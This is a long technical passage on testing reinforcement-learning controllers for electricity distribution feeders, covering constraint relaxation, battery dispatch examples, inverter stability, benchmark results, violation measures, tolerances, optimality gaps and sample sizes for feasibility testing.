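Voltage and current limits, like most power system constraints, apply at every moment, but some developers relax them into a limit on the accumulated violation (*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, 2024). Algorithms handle accumulated limits more easily, according to *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for transmission grids. A strict limit also gives an exploring policy little to learn from, because it returns only "feasible" or "infeasible", as Zhang, Shen and colleagues observe in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026). In that study of switching on transmission grids, they replaced their voltage and line limits with a cost that rises gradually.

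The relaxed limit is much weaker than a limit that applies at every time step. Suppose it allows an average of 0.02 pu of total excess voltage per day. A policy can meet this allowance by exceeding the voltage limit by 0.02 pu for one step every day, or by staying within the limit for nine days and accumulating 0.2 pu of excess on the tenth. If developers combine all limits into one cost with one multiplier, as *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does, a policy can also offset more voltage violations with fewer overloads.

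An allowance of zero would close these loopholes, because the cost is never negative and can average zero only if violations never occur. Training may still fail to eliminate violations. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied a zero allowance to the heating of a building. In all ten training runs, violations remained even after the multiplier reached its cap of 100, where it acts as a fixed penalty. Some episodes started outside the comfort range, so no policy could avoid every violation. A feeder has the same problem in hours when no dispatch meets every limit.

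A policy may exceed its violation allowance even when that allowance is set slightly above zero. *Learning When to Act* (2026) used an allowance of 0.01 on standard control tasks outside the power sector. On a simulated quadrotor, the policy with an adjustable multiplier had a violation rate of 35% at its best checkpoint and 59% at the end of training.

### A battery that sells too early

A reward can make a brief violation the controller's best choice. In the one-line feeder, for example, the battery at the far end holds 0.4 MWh. Energy sells for €300 per MWh between 18:00 and 19:00 and for €100 afterwards. Between 20:00 and 20:30, homes at the far end draw 1.1 pu of power. By the full DistFlow equations, the line can deliver only about 0.927 pu before the far-end voltage falls below 0.95 pu. That voltage is 0.952 pu if the battery supplies 0.2 pu of power during the half-hour, which takes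 0.1 MWh, but only 0.940 pu if the battery is empty.

Selling everything at the peak earns €120, while keeping 0.1 MWh for later earns €90 + €10 = €100. If the penalty for a violating half-hour is less than €20, the policy with the highest reward empties the battery and breaks the limit, and more training makes the controller better at finding that policy. A penalty of €25 prevents the violation this evening, but not on an evening when the peak price is €400 and selling the 0.1 MWh early gains €30.

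A multiplier can instead set the penalty, with an allowance of one violating half-hour every ten days. If prices vary from day to day, the multiplier settles at a level where selling early is profitable, after the penalty, on one evening in ten. The policy then breaks the limit on those evenings, which have the highest peak prices. They may also have the lowest voltage, because high prices often coincide with heavy demand. If every evening were identical, the best policy within the allowance would break the limit at random, on average one evening in ten.

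Discounting can also encourage early sale. With γ = 0.995 per half-hour, a penalty two hours ahead keeps 98% of its weight. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (Liu, Giraldo and colleagues, 2025) used γ = 0.5 with data at 15-minute intervals, so a penalty two hours ahead counts for 1/256 of its value. With that discounting, only a penalty above about €7,700 would stop the early sale in the example. The batteries in that study kept enough energy for later, but each held 3 MWh and could deliver at most 60 kW. They could hardly run out, because their usable charge would last 40 hours at full power.

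The usual penalty for ending the day away from a target charge does not solve this, because the battery can run out at 7 pm, fail to supply the evening load and still recharge to the target before midnight. A learned policy can also charge and discharge a battery at the wrong times when no limit is involved. *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026) simulated a commercial site with a 200 kWh battery. On a sunny day, a conventional optimiser emptied the battery before midday to make room for solar energy, then discharged it again in the evening price peak. The learned policy charged and discharged unnecessarily and matched its energy use poorly to the price periods.

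### Devices that react to one another

Many learned controllers run locally. An inverter measures its own voltage, adjusts its reactive power, measures again and repeats. Let d be the deviation from 1.00 pu at the far end of the one-line feeder, and let the inverter cut its reactive power by k times d at each step. In the linear model, one unit of reactive power changes the voltage by about x = 0.05 pu, so

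d(next) = (1 − 0.05k) d.

The deviation shrinks toward zero if k is between 0 and 40. With k = 25, each step multiplies it by −0.25, so the voltage overshoots slightly, then settles.

If a neighbour installs an identical inverter at the same node, both respond to the same deviation, so the multiplier becomes 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.5. A voltage of 1.020 pu then moves to 0.970, 1.045 and 0.933 pu in three steps. Each inverter is stable alone, but together they break the limit, even starting from a voltage well inside the band. Their ratings cap the size of the swings but do not necessarily stop them.

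Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, derived a general version of this condition, which caps the slope of each inverter's response according to the power network's reactances. Without the cap, controllers they trained on a 33-bus feeder produced large voltage oscillations, even though training had converged. With the cap built into the neural network's structure, the voltages settled, and the average cost was 18% lower than with a linear rule. The study predates current controllers, but the mechanism is a property of the feeder and so should still apply.

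The slopes that regulate voltage best may lie close to the unstable ones. *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* (2025) compared several stability conditions for conventional inverter rules and found that the most restrictive gave the worst voltage regulation. Raising the slopes of one stable design by 10% made the simulated voltages oscillate until they exceeded the grid's limits. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (Yuan, Feng et al., 2025) extended the stability conditions to learned controllers that share measurements, which allows looser restrictions on each controller. Stability guarantees only that the voltage settles, and it may still settle outside the limits if the inverters run out of reactive power.

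### Agents that see only part of the feeder

Liu and colleagues trained a separate agent for each battery on an 18-bus low-voltage network, using only data from that battery's smart meter, which avoids collecting customers' data centrally. The other batteries were idle during training, so each agent learned to act strongly enough to correct the voltage alone.

When Liu and colleagues tested three battery agents one at a time, each reduced the number of violations. When all three ran together, they charged at the same time and pushed the voltage below 0.95 pu. Liu and colleagues then scaled down every agent's power by a common factor and let neighbouring agents adjust their planned actions together. With three agents, factors above about 0.5 kept the voltages in range, but with six agents, only factors below about 0.4 did. Because the factors that worked for three agents failed for six, a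 utility would have to retest such a controller as customers install new devices.

Each agent also had to estimate voltage from its meter readings. After two rounds of correction, the error was typically within ±2%, or up to two-fifths of the distance between nominal voltage and a ±5% limit.

### Stale data

Delays make a local controller less stable. If the inverter on the one-line feeder reacts to the previous step's voltage, the deviation follows d(next) = d − 0.05k d(previous), and it dies out only if k is below 20, half the limit without the delay. A slope of 30, which is stable when the inverter reacts to the current voltage, produces growing oscillations.

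A single outdated command from a central controller can cause a violation. Suppose solar output at the far end is 1.0 pu, homes there draw 0.7 pu, and the controller tells the battery to charge at 0.5 pu. A cloud then cuts solar output to 0.2 pu. Until the next command arrives, the line must deliver 1.0 pu and the far-end voltage falls to 0.946 pu. If that next command is lost, the problem lasts longer if the battery keeps following its last command. *CALF* (2026) lists this as a standard way to handle missing messages.

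*CALF*, which studies reinforcement learning over unreliable networks, reports that earlier work consistently found that untreated delays severely degrade performance and that training with delays makes policies more robust. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) notes that agents reacting to delayed information about their neighbours can behave very differently as a group.

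### PowerZooJax: twelve agents on a 141-bus feeder

*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) is a benchmark of five power system tasks. In one task, twelve agents control four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads on a balanced model of a 141-bus feeder. Each episode covers one day in 48 half-hour steps and uses Australian demand data and British solar data. Each agent observes the voltages at its own bus and four nearby buses, the lowest, highest and mean voltage on the feeder, the time and the state of its device. All agents share one reward, which rises as line losses fall. Three violation costs cover voltages outside 0.94–1.06 pu, line overloads and device constraints.

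The benchmark compares three learned policies against two baselines. One baseline applies no control, and the other is a droop rule, in which each device adjusts its reactive power in proportion to its local voltage. Two of the learned policies use a fixed voltage penalty, one with weight 4 and the other with weight 8. The third, the constrained variant, uses a Lagrange multiplier. Each result below is an average over 150 simulated days, 30 for each of five training runs.

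| Method | Line losses (MW) | Violating steps per day, training conditions | Band tightened to 0.96–1.04 pu | Heavier load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.2052 | 0 | 8.73 | 0.93 |
| Droop rule | 0.2031 | 0 | 5.97 | 0.33 |
| Learned, fixed penalty (either weight) | 0.1974 | 0 | 4.91 | 0.23 |
| Learned, constrained variant | 0.2051 | 0.0067 | 7.94 | 0.83 |

Under training conditions the task hardly tests safety, because doing nothing already keeps every voltage in range. The constrained variant's figure of 0.0067 amounts to one half-hour with a violation in 150 days. Scoring the same dispatches against the tighter band separates the methods, but even the best policy was outside this band in about one step in ten.

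On this feeder, the constrained variant was barely better than no control. Its losses were statistically indistinguishable, and it reduced violations in the tighter band by 9%, compared with 44% for the fixed-penalty policies. The other learned policies also had a voltage penalty, so the experiment compares two ways of penalizing violations and does not show that constraints make policies less safe. Voltage violations almost never occurred in training, so the penalties rarely applied, which probably explains why doubling the fixed penalty made no difference. The constrained variant also used one multiplier for all three of its penalties, one of which penalizes wasted solar power and batteries that hit their charge limits. That penalty may have taught the agents to do less.

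Results on the benchmark's other tasks were mixed. On a 33-bus feeder with six flexible loads, a policy trained only to reduce losses cut the average number of buses violating voltage limits from 0.207 per step with no control to 0.0003. The policy trained with a multiplier cut it only to 0.017 and saved less energy. On a 118-bus transmission grid, lines were overloaded in 36% of steps under a policy trained only to reduce cost. Adding the multiplier lowered this to 6% and eliminated shortfalls in reserve capacity, but raised daily operating cost from £1.58 million to £3.50 million. Multipliers may therefore help most where violations are common in training and saving money conflicts with avoiding them.

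The 141-bus results provide no evidence about overvoltage because the highest voltage never rose above the substation's 1.000 pu, even in a test with twice the solar capacity. Supplying reactive power near the loads reduces losses and raises low voltages, so the fixed-penalty policies could improve both at once. On a feeder with too much solar output, the same action would push voltages further above the limit.

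### Exploration, and violations in training versus use

Reinforcement learning trains a policy partly by trying actions whose effects are not yet known. On a live feeder, customers would bear the consequences. Training there would also take too long, because the 10 million steps used for the 141-bus task correspond to about 570 years of half-hourly operation. Developers therefore train controllers in simulators, but a controller that continues to learn after deployment would still try such actions on the real network.

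Akter and Nazaripouya address this with human assistance simulated by a program that acts as the operator. During training, a power flow calculation checks the voltages each action would produce before it is applied. If any would break a limit, the program tries switching a capacitor, then changing the batteries' reactive power, and finally changing their active power. The policy learns from both the rejected action and the corrected one, combined using an adjustable multiplier.

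Violations in training fell rapidly to nearly zero, but they were counted after the policy's actions had been corrected. The low count shows that the corrections work but doesn't show whether the policy is safe without them. Akter and Nazaripouya therefore tested the trained policies without corrections over 50 simulated days of 24 intervals. PPO and SAC are two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. The violation rate is the share of all bus and phase voltages outside 0.95–1.05 pu.

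| Method | Violation rate in use | Largest deviation from nominal (pu) | Line losses (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.82% | 0.075 | 11.0 |
| SAC | 0.49% | 0.058 | 5.0 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 0.41% | 0.061 | 5.4 |
| Rule-based corrections in training, no multiplier | 0.36% | 0.057 | 5.6 |
| Simulated operator and multiplier | 0% | 0.049 | 4.4 |

Adding a multiplier to SAC made violations slightly rarer but the worst one larger. This can happen because a constraint on the expected total violation doesn't limit the size of any single violation. The combined method had no violations and the lowest losses, so the policy evidently learned something from the corrections. However, its largest deviation was only 0.001 pu inside the limit. Even if future days resemble the test days, zero violations in 50 days is compatible, at 95% confidence, with violations on up to about 6% of days.

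These rates count individual voltages, not whole dispatches. If the feeder has roughly 40 bus and phase voltages, a rate of 0.41% could mean that anywhere from 0.4% to 16% of intervals contain a violation.

### Why use these controllers

Reinforcement learning needs no solved examples, so training can include hours with no feasible dispatch. It can also handle on/off devices such as capacitors together with continuous setpoints. A trained policy needs no power flow calculation at run time, and a local policy can respond to a passing cloud without waiting for the control centre. On the 141-bus feeder, the fixed-penalty policies had 2.8% lower losses than the droop rule and 18% fewer violating steps in the tighter band.

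Training is also becoming faster. PowerZooJax ran the whole simulation on one GPU and completed the 10 million training steps in 79 seconds, compared with about 17 hours when the grid simulation ran on a CPU. A utility could therefore retrain its controller whenever customers install new devices. Developers can also add a safety layer that corrects actions before they reach the devices, or try to prove bounds on a policy's worst behaviour.

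The simulator still needs a grid model. Liu and colleagues avoided needing one by building each agent's simulator from its meter readings. Training took about a third as long as with a full power flow model, but the final rewards differed by roughly 30%.

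## How to score a dispatch: reference simulation, tolerances and violation measures

Published violation rates are hard to compare because developers count different things. Zhu and colleagues counted whole dispatches, Akter and Nazaripouya counted individual voltages, and PowerZooJax counts time steps. To compare controllers, a tester has to score every dispatch the same way.

To score a dispatch, the tester takes only the setpoints from the controller, enters them in a simulator of the feeder along with the loads and sunshine of the test case, and runs a full AC power flow. If the power flow finds no solution, the dispatch fails. Otherwise the tester compares every voltage, current and device output with its limits, and the dispatch passes only if none violates a limit by more than a small tolerance stated in advance.

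### The reference power flow

*ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) scored twelve learning methods this way on transmission systems of 30 to 300 buses. Some of the methods also predict quantities such as the voltage at every bus, but only the generators' active power and voltage setpoints enter the power flow, which recalculates everything else. On a feeder, the corresponding setpoints are the active and reactive power of inverters and batteries.

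The power flow should use the loads and sunshine at the moment the dispatch takes effect, even if the controller worked from older readings. The tester must also decide whether regulating transformers and switched capacitors may react during the power flow. A regulator that steps down the voltage can remove an overvoltage, so results with free and locked regulators are not comparable.

The usual simulator for unbalanced feeders is OpenDSS, an open-source program from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). EPRI's *What is OpenDSS?* lists multiphase circuit analysis and the development of the IEEE test feeders among the program's uses. *Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks* (2026) replaced a balanced 118-bus transmission model with OpenDSS feeders because the balanced model could not represent single-phase branches. Utilities and consultants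 also use the commercial program CYMDIST for detailed studies, according to the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG).

The controller's own simplified model cannot be used to check its dispatch, because the check would share any error in the model. *Robust Dynamic Operating Envelopes in Unbalanced Three-Phase Distribution Systems* (2026) calculated how much power customers could import on a two-node feeder derived from the IEEE 13-node one. The version that used a linear model included a margin for uncertain loads, but voltages in a full AC power flow still fell below 0.95 pu because the linear model was inaccurate. *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* reports that, on part of a real feeder in Vermont, voltages from the common linear model differed from a full power flow by up to 0.005 pu, a tenth of the distance between nominal voltage and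 a ±5% limit.

Good simulators differ from each other by much less. *Interactive Power Flow in the Browser* (2026) compared a new simulator, tellegen, with OpenDSS on 56 reference cases covering several types of load. The largest voltage difference was about 0.0000001 V. The feeder comparisons in the same study disabled active controls, so they do not show whether the two programs model regulators the same way. Simulators can also agree on a wrong voltage if the feeder data is wrong, for example if the utility's records put a house on the wrong phase.

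### When the power flow finds no solution

Some dispatches have no operating point. On the one-line feeder, the full DistFlow equations have a solution only if the far end draws less than about 4.14 pu of active power. Above that, no voltage can deliver the power, and running the simulator longer will not find one. A real feeder would suffer voltage collapse or trip its protection.

A power flow can also fail for numerical reasons, such as a poor starting guess. EPRI's *OpenDSS Solution Techniques* gives 4 to 10 iterations as typical for a first power flow on a distribution system, so a case still running after hundreds is worth retrying from another starting point or in another program. In the tellegen study, 127 of 128 feeders converged, and OpenDSS also failed to solve the other one in 1,000 iterations. If every attempt fails, the dispatch should count as infeasible, because the operator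 cannot know what voltages it would produce.

Leaving out cases that do not converge can make a bad controller look acceptable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 dispatches do not converge and 10 others exceed a limit. The failure rate is 6%, but a tester who drops the 50 will report 1.1%. Liu and colleagues calculate accuracy, violations and cost only over converged cases, though they do publish the convergence rates. On the 300-bus system, a method that predicts which limits will bind converged in 3.3% of cases, so its averages describe about 33 of the 1,000 test cases and its feasibility rate cannot be above 3.3%.

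### Choosing a tolerance

A tolerance is necessary because the best dispatch often lies exactly on a limit, where rounding in the power flow can push it to either side. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) applied the same tolerances to every method it tested on two synthetic transmission grids. It counted a violation when a voltage was more than 0.0001 pu beyond its limit, a line carried more than 100.1% of its rating, or a generator exceeded its range by more than 0.1 MW or 0.1 Mvar.

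A larger tolerance can remove most or all of the violations counted. The controller described earlier aims exactly at the voltage limit of the one-line feeder, with a random error of 0.01 pu in its power setpoint. With no tolerance, half its dispatches count as infeasible. With a tolerance of 0.0001 pu the share is about 41%, and with 0.001 pu it is about 1%. The three or four undervoltages that Panagi and colleagues found on their Cypriot network would all disappear with a tolerance of 0.001 pu.

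Neither choice is wrong. A tolerance of 0.001 pu is 0.12 V on a 120 V supply, which no customer would notice, but a controller that uses the whole tolerance on every sunny day has in effect raised the limit. It is best to publish the feasibility rate at two or three tolerances, including one close to the numerical accuracy of the power flow.

The physical size of a per-unit tolerance also depends on the base. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning Acceleration for Large-Scale AC-OPF with Topology Changes* (2026) allows a power mismatch of 0.01 pu at a bus. That is 1 MW on the usual 100 MVA base of a transmission study, but it would be 10 kW, the load of several homes, on the 1 MVA base of the one-line feeder.

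The solver's reference solutions need the same check. In Kemabonta and colleagues' tests on a 500-bus South Carolina grid, pandapower's solver reported success in 494 of 500 cases, but 98.8% of the solutions they compared exceeded a line rating by more than the tolerance. Its costs also differed from IPOPT's by a median of 0.9%. A developer who trained or scored a network on those solutions would have used references that mostly violated line ratings.

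### Measures of violation

Let e(i, b) be the amount by which test case i exceeds the voltage limit at bus b, or zero if the voltage is within the limit. With N cases and B buses, the common measures are:

feasibility rate = share of cases in which every quantity is within its limit, to the stated tolerance

mean violation = sum of all e(i, b) / (N × B)

mean of per-case largest violation = (1/N) × sum over cases of the largest e(i, b) in that case

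largest violation = the largest e(i, b) over all cases and buses.

In a hypothetical example, controller A produces 1,000 dispatches on a 100-bus feeder, and ten of them exceed the voltage limit by 0.02 pu, each at a single bus. Controller B exceeds the limit in all 1,000 cases, also at a single bus, but only by 0.0002 pu. The last column gives a typical way to report each of controller A's figures.

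| Measure | Controller A | Controller B | Controller A in a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility rate, no tolerance | 99% | 0% | "99% of dispatches are feasible" |
| Mean violation | 0.000002 pu | 0.000002 pu | "violations are negligible" |
| Mean of per-case largest violation | 0.0002 pu | 0.0002 pu | "mean maximum violation of 2 × 10⁻⁴ pu" |
| Largest violation | 0.02 pu | 0.0002 pu | "worst-case violation of 0.02 pu" |
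| Share of voltages within limits | 99.99% | 99% | "99.99% constraint satisfaction" |

All of these statements about controller A are correct, but they leave different impressions. If the limit is 1.05 pu, ten of controller A's dispatches give some customers 128.4 V on a 120 V supply, which is above even the top of ANSI Range B. Controller B never exceeds the limit by more than 0.024 V. The two controllers have the same mean violation and the same mean of the largest violation in each case, so neither measure distinguishes them.

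The mean violation also falls as the feeder grows. If controller A ran a 1,000-bus feeder and made the same ten errors, its mean violation would be ten times smaller. *Distributed Energy System Design including Unbalanced AC Power Flow* (Steven, Klymenko and Short, 2026) reports a wide gap between the mean and largest violations on the European low-voltage test feeder with 55 homes. The dispatches came from a conventional optimiser, split into parallel subproblems, and were rechecked with a power flow. At one stage of the optimisation, the average overvoltage was 0.004%, the largest was 0.205%, and 7.84% of the upper voltage limits were broken. The average includes buses with no violation, and over the broken limits alone it would be about 0.05%. Even the largest overvoltage is only about half a volt on a 230 V supply, so the dispatch nearly met the voltage limits. The recheck did not cover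 line flows.

The mean of each case's largest violation does not shrink with feeder size in this way, and both Liu and colleagues and *Scaling Laws of Machine Learning for Optimal Power Flow* (2026) use it. Nguyen and colleagues, who study feeders with changing switch positions, take the largest violation over all the network limits and power flow equations together. Other measures give different values for the same dispatches. *LUMINA* (2026), a benchmark for transmission grids, takes the square root of the sum of squared violations in each case, averages it over the cases and divides by the square root of the number of buses. For controller A's voltages, this would give 0.00002 pu.

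Adding different kinds of violation together can also misrepresent their relative severity. Liu and colleagues rank methods by an equal-weight sum of voltage, power and line-loading violations, so 0.02 pu of voltage counts the same as a 2% overload, although the voltage violation would matter more on most feeders. *PGLearn* (2025), a toolkit for training and testing neural networks on transmission grids, recommends reporting the average, maximum and total violation and the share of limits broken separately for each group of limits. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) lists the median, 95th percentile and maximum for each group, which shows whether large violations are typical or rare.

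*PGLearn* also recommends measuring the distance to the nearest feasible dispatch, because a small violation may need a large correction. On the one-line feeder, a setpoint of 1.12 pu violates the voltage limit by only about 0.002 pu, but without reactive power the plant has to cut its output by 0.042 pu, or 42 kW, to meet the limit.

### How long violations last

Controller A's ten bad dispatches could be five-minute intervals in different weeks or 50 consecutive minutes on one afternoon. Two measures of duration are the total time outside the limits and the longest unbroken spell. To calculate them, the tester has to simulate consecutive intervals and carry the battery charge and regulator positions from one to the next.

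A single power flow is not enough to score a dispatch. According to EPRI's *OpenDSS Distribution System*, engineers who used an early version on an area with varying renewable generation found that calculating only one instant missed overloads and overvoltages. The developers therefore added daily and yearly simulations, such as one covering all 8,760 hours of a year. These simulations are fairly quick because each power flow starts from the previous solution and typically needs only two or three iterations.

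Whether a violation breaks a standard also depends on its duration. EN 50160 applies to ten-minute averages, so a five-minute interval at 1.12 pu followed by one at 1.07 pu averages about 1.095 pu and stays under the 1.10 pu limit. On a low-voltage network, 5% of a week's averages, or about 8.4 hours, may fall below 0.90 pu. A hard band applied to every interval will therefore count violations that the standard allows. The hard band is still useful for comparing controllers, but a utility must also calculate the averages to know whether it will break the standard.

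### Why an infeasible dispatch can look cheaper than the optimum

The optimality gap measures how much worse a dispatch scores on the objective than the solver's solution:

optimality gap = (cost of the dispatch − cost of the solver's solution) / cost of the solver's solution × 100%.

A dispatch that breaks a limit can cost less than the solver's optimum, because the solver must meet every limit. Suppose homes next to the substation of the one-line feeder draw 2 pu, and the utility buys whatever the solar plant does not supply. The best feasible dispatch injects 1.078 pu at the far end, and the utility buys about 0.975 pu after line losses. If the controller sets the injection to 1.12 pu instead, the voltage rises to about 1.052 pu and the utility buys 0.937 pu. The gap is −3.9%, so the infeasible dispatch looks better than the optimum.

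A large negative gap is a warning sign of limit violations. On the 30-bus transmission system in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, a network trained on cost and penalties had a gap of −30.5% and some of the largest violations of any method. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel, making the average look small. Kemabonta and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value of each gap, but readers then cannot tell which dispatches had suspiciously low costs.

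Kemabonta and colleagues tested GridSFM, a network that Microsoft pretrained on many transmission grids. After further training on 100 examples from a synthetic 2,000-bus model of Texas, its median gap was 0.44%, but 24.1% of its predictions overloaded a line, and in the median case the worst bus was out of balance by 89 MW. A version trained on 1,000 examples had a larger gap (1.36%) but fewer overloads (17.9%) and a smaller worst imbalance (56 MW). Choosing by gap alone would therefore have favored the version with more violations.

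A negative gap does not prove that a dispatch is infeasible, because solvers such as IPOPT may stop at a local optimum. In Panagi and colleagues' most heavily loaded scenario, IPOPT found a schedule costing 89.1. Another formulation, which they judged exact in the scenarios they examined, found one costing 85.1, so a feasible dispatch could have a gap of −4.5% against IPOPT. Percentage gaps also mislead when the cost is small. On the 8,500-node feeder, Nguyen and colleagues' controller had a gap of 1.5%, or $0.06.

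The fairest comparison uses only dispatches that pass the power flow check and reports the feasibility rate next to the gap. Cases that pass may be easier than cases that fail, so a comparison of two controllers should use the cases that both pass. *PGLearn* also suggests measuring the distance between the dispatch and the solver's solution, but this can penalise a good dispatch. In one example on the 123-bus feeder from Nguyen and colleagues' soft-constrained study, setpoints differed from IPOPT's by up to 26 kW and 72 kvar, while the objective differed by only 0.16%.

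### How many test cases are enough

Suppose a controller passes all of 1,000 independent test cases. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. For n cases without failure, this upper limit is roughly 3/n.

A year contains 105,120 five-minute intervals, so a failure rate of up to 0.3% means up to about 315 infeasible dispatches a year, or 26 hours in total. To show with the same confidence that the controller fails in fewer than ten intervals a year, the tester needs about 31,500 cases without a failure, and to show fewer than one, about 315,000. Controller A failed in ten of 1,000 cases, so its estimated failure rate is 1%, with a 95% upper limit of about 1.7%, or nearly 1,800 intervals a year.

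After 1,000 independent test cases, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of future cases will exceed the largest violation seen. The test does not show how large those violations could be. Establishing a maximum requires a verified bound, which is a proven upper limit on the violation over a stated range of inputs.

Checking feasibility takes one run of the controller and one power flow per case, whereas measuring the optimality gap also requires a solver's solution. Nguyen and colleagues generated 200,000 training cases in a few minutes but needed several hours to solve their test sets of 2,000 cases per feeder with IPOPT. A tester could therefore measure the feasibility rate on hundreds of thousands of cases and the gap on a few thousand.

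These limits assume independent cases, and test cases from a feeder's history are not independent. If the voltage is too high at 12:00, it is probably too high at 12:05. Suppose the 1,000 cases come from 20 days, with 50 intervals from each. If all intervals on a day pass or fail together, the test really contains 20 cases, and the upper limit after no failures is 14% of days. If the correlation between intervals on the same day is 0.5, a common approximation for the effective number of cases gives

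1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 39,

and the upper limit is about 7%. Taking one interval from each of many days gives more information than taking many from a few.

Overlap between training and test cases is a different problem, because the network has been trained on the answers to some of the test cases. In Kemabonta and colleagues' test on the South Carolina grid, 85 of the 500 test cases were identical to training cases, mainly because a grid has a limited number of single-line and single-generator outages. Leaving out the repeated cases changed the median cost gaps by at most 0.31 percentage points, so the overlap had little effect in this study.

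All of these limits also apply only to conditions like those sampled, so a large test on mild days says little about a heatwave.

### Hours when no dispatch is feasible

On a very hot evening, demand may be so high that no combination of battery and inverter settings keeps the voltage within limits. Counting such an infeasible case against the controller is unfair, but deleting it makes the test easier than real operation. *PGLearn* keeps infeasible cases in a separate dataset, and Nguyen and colleagues scored feasible and infeasible cases separately.

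Suppose 120 of 1,000 test cases have no feasible dispatch, and the controller produces a feasible one in 860. Its feasibility rate is 86% over all cases and 97.7% over the 880 that can be solved. The tester should report both, because the utility can work out from the lower rate how often customers will experience a violation, while the higher rate measures the controller's own performance. For the other 120 cases, the tester can use a solver to find the dispatch with the smallest possible violation and measure how much further the controller's dispatch exceeds the limits.

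It can be hard to tell which cases belong in this group, since a solver that treats limits as strict may fail because no feasible dispatch exists or because it gets stuck. In Kemabonta and colleagues' study, IPOPT and a second solver failed on the same 2 Texas and 12 South Carolina cases. This agreement makes infeasibility more likely, but they still call solver failure only a proxy for it. A tester can reduce the uncertainty by running the solver from several starting points. Any feasible dispatch, including the controller's own, proves that the case can be solved.

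### Soft limits

A hard limit separates dispatches into feasible and infeasible, whereas a soft limit only adds a price for each violation to the objective. In Nguyen and colleagues' soft-constrained study of November 2026, the voltage penalty at a node with voltage V and upper limit Vmax is

ρ × max(V² − Vmax², 0),

where ρ is a weight, and a matching term covers the lower limit. The penalties add up over all nodes. With a limit of 1.05 pu, one node at 1.07 pu costs 0.0424ρ, and two nodes at 1.06 pu cost 0.0422ρ together. The solver is therefore almost indifferent between them, although 1.07 pu is more likely to disconnect an inverter. A soft penalty is a reasonable guide for choosing a dispatch, but it does not replace the largest violation in a test report.

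Soft limits also change what a violation count means, because the reference solver can break them too. In the earlier comparison of penalties, IPOPT's solutions broke limits in nearly as many cases as the network's did. The network alone broke a limit in at least 1.0%, 4.7% and 0.6% of cases on the 123-, 240- and 906-bus feeders, calculated by subtracting IPOPT's share of cases from the network's. The true shares are higher if there were also cases in which only IPOPT broke a limit.

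The mean optimality gaps, including penalties, were 0.32%, 0.92% and 0.56%. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the network, without retraining it, on conditions that differed from those in training. They multiplied every load and every plant's available solar power by 1 ± (δ + δ|Z|), where Z is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the sign is random. At δ = 0.2, every input changes by at least 20%, and by 36% on average.

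On the 906-bus feeder, the mean gap under this shift rose to 15.80%, but the median was only 0.06%, and 87% of cases stayed within 1%. The remaining 13% must therefore have had an average gap of more than 100%. The 123-bus feeder showed a milder version of the same pattern, with a mean of 9.50%, a median of 0.21% and 74% of cases within 1%. The controller worked well in most cases and badly in a few, and a utility would want to know which ones. Reporting only the median would make the shift seem to have almost no effect, while reporting only the mean would suggest mediocre performance everywhere.

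Almost all of the increase came from voltage penalties. The economic cost stayed within about 0.2% of IPOPT's, so scoring the same dispatches on operating cost alone would have missed the problem. On the 240-bus feeder, the mean gap fell as the shift grew, from 0.76% at δ = 0.05 to 0.49% at δ = 0.2, although the network's absolute difference from IPOPT hardly changed. The percentage fell because IPOPT's own objective roughly doubled as its voltage penalties rose.

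## Choosing test conditions, including ones absent from training

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. A controller that never fails under its training conditions may fail most of the time after a shift. The choice of test cases therefore matters as much as their number.

### Random variation around a base load

Most published studies start from one set of loads, the base case, and vary each load at random. This is easy, needs no measurements and produces as many cases as the tester wants. But if the loads vary independently, their variations mostly cancel in the total. On a feeder with 100 equal loads, each with a standard deviation of 12%, the total has a standard deviation of only 1.2% and rises 5% above the base in about one case in 65,000. A hot evening raises nearly every load at once, so a test with independent variation would almost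 never include these conditions.

Adding a shared factor fixes this. Each load becomes

base load × (1 + c + e),

where c is the same for every load in a test case and e differs from load to load. If c and e each have a standard deviation of 8.5%, a single load still varies by 12%, but the total now varies by 8.5% and exceeds the base by 20% in nearly 1% of cases. Solar plants need a shared factor too, because the same clouds cover the whole feeder. The independent part still matters, since it produces cases in which one branch is heavily loaded and the next is nearly empty.

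Random test cases, even correlated ones, miss anything left out of the formula that generates them. They have no order in time, so they cannot test how a controller manages a battery. Unless the tester links load to sunshine and temperature, the cases also include unlikely combinations of the three and may miss likely ones.

### Recorded days

Recorded load and solar data preserve the order of events in a day, such as the morning rise, the clouds and the evening peak. Failure rates over many recorded days come closest to what customers would experience. The load and solar records should come from the same place and the same days. PowerZooJax pairs Australian demand with British solar data, so a hot day in the demand record has no connection to the sunshine in the solar record.

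A year of historical data includes only one hottest evening and none of the heat pumps customers will install later. Many meters record only the difference between a home's consumption and its solar output, so the tester must separate the two before simulating more solar panels.

### Stress cases

The tester can construct rare conditions directly. The table lists seven for the one-line feeder, whose far-end voltage must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 pu. For each condition, it gives the far-end voltage if the controller fails to adjust.

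| Stress case | Change on the one-line feeder | Far-end voltage (pu) |
|---|---|---|
| Evening peak | Homes draw 1.1 pu and the battery is empty | 0.940 |
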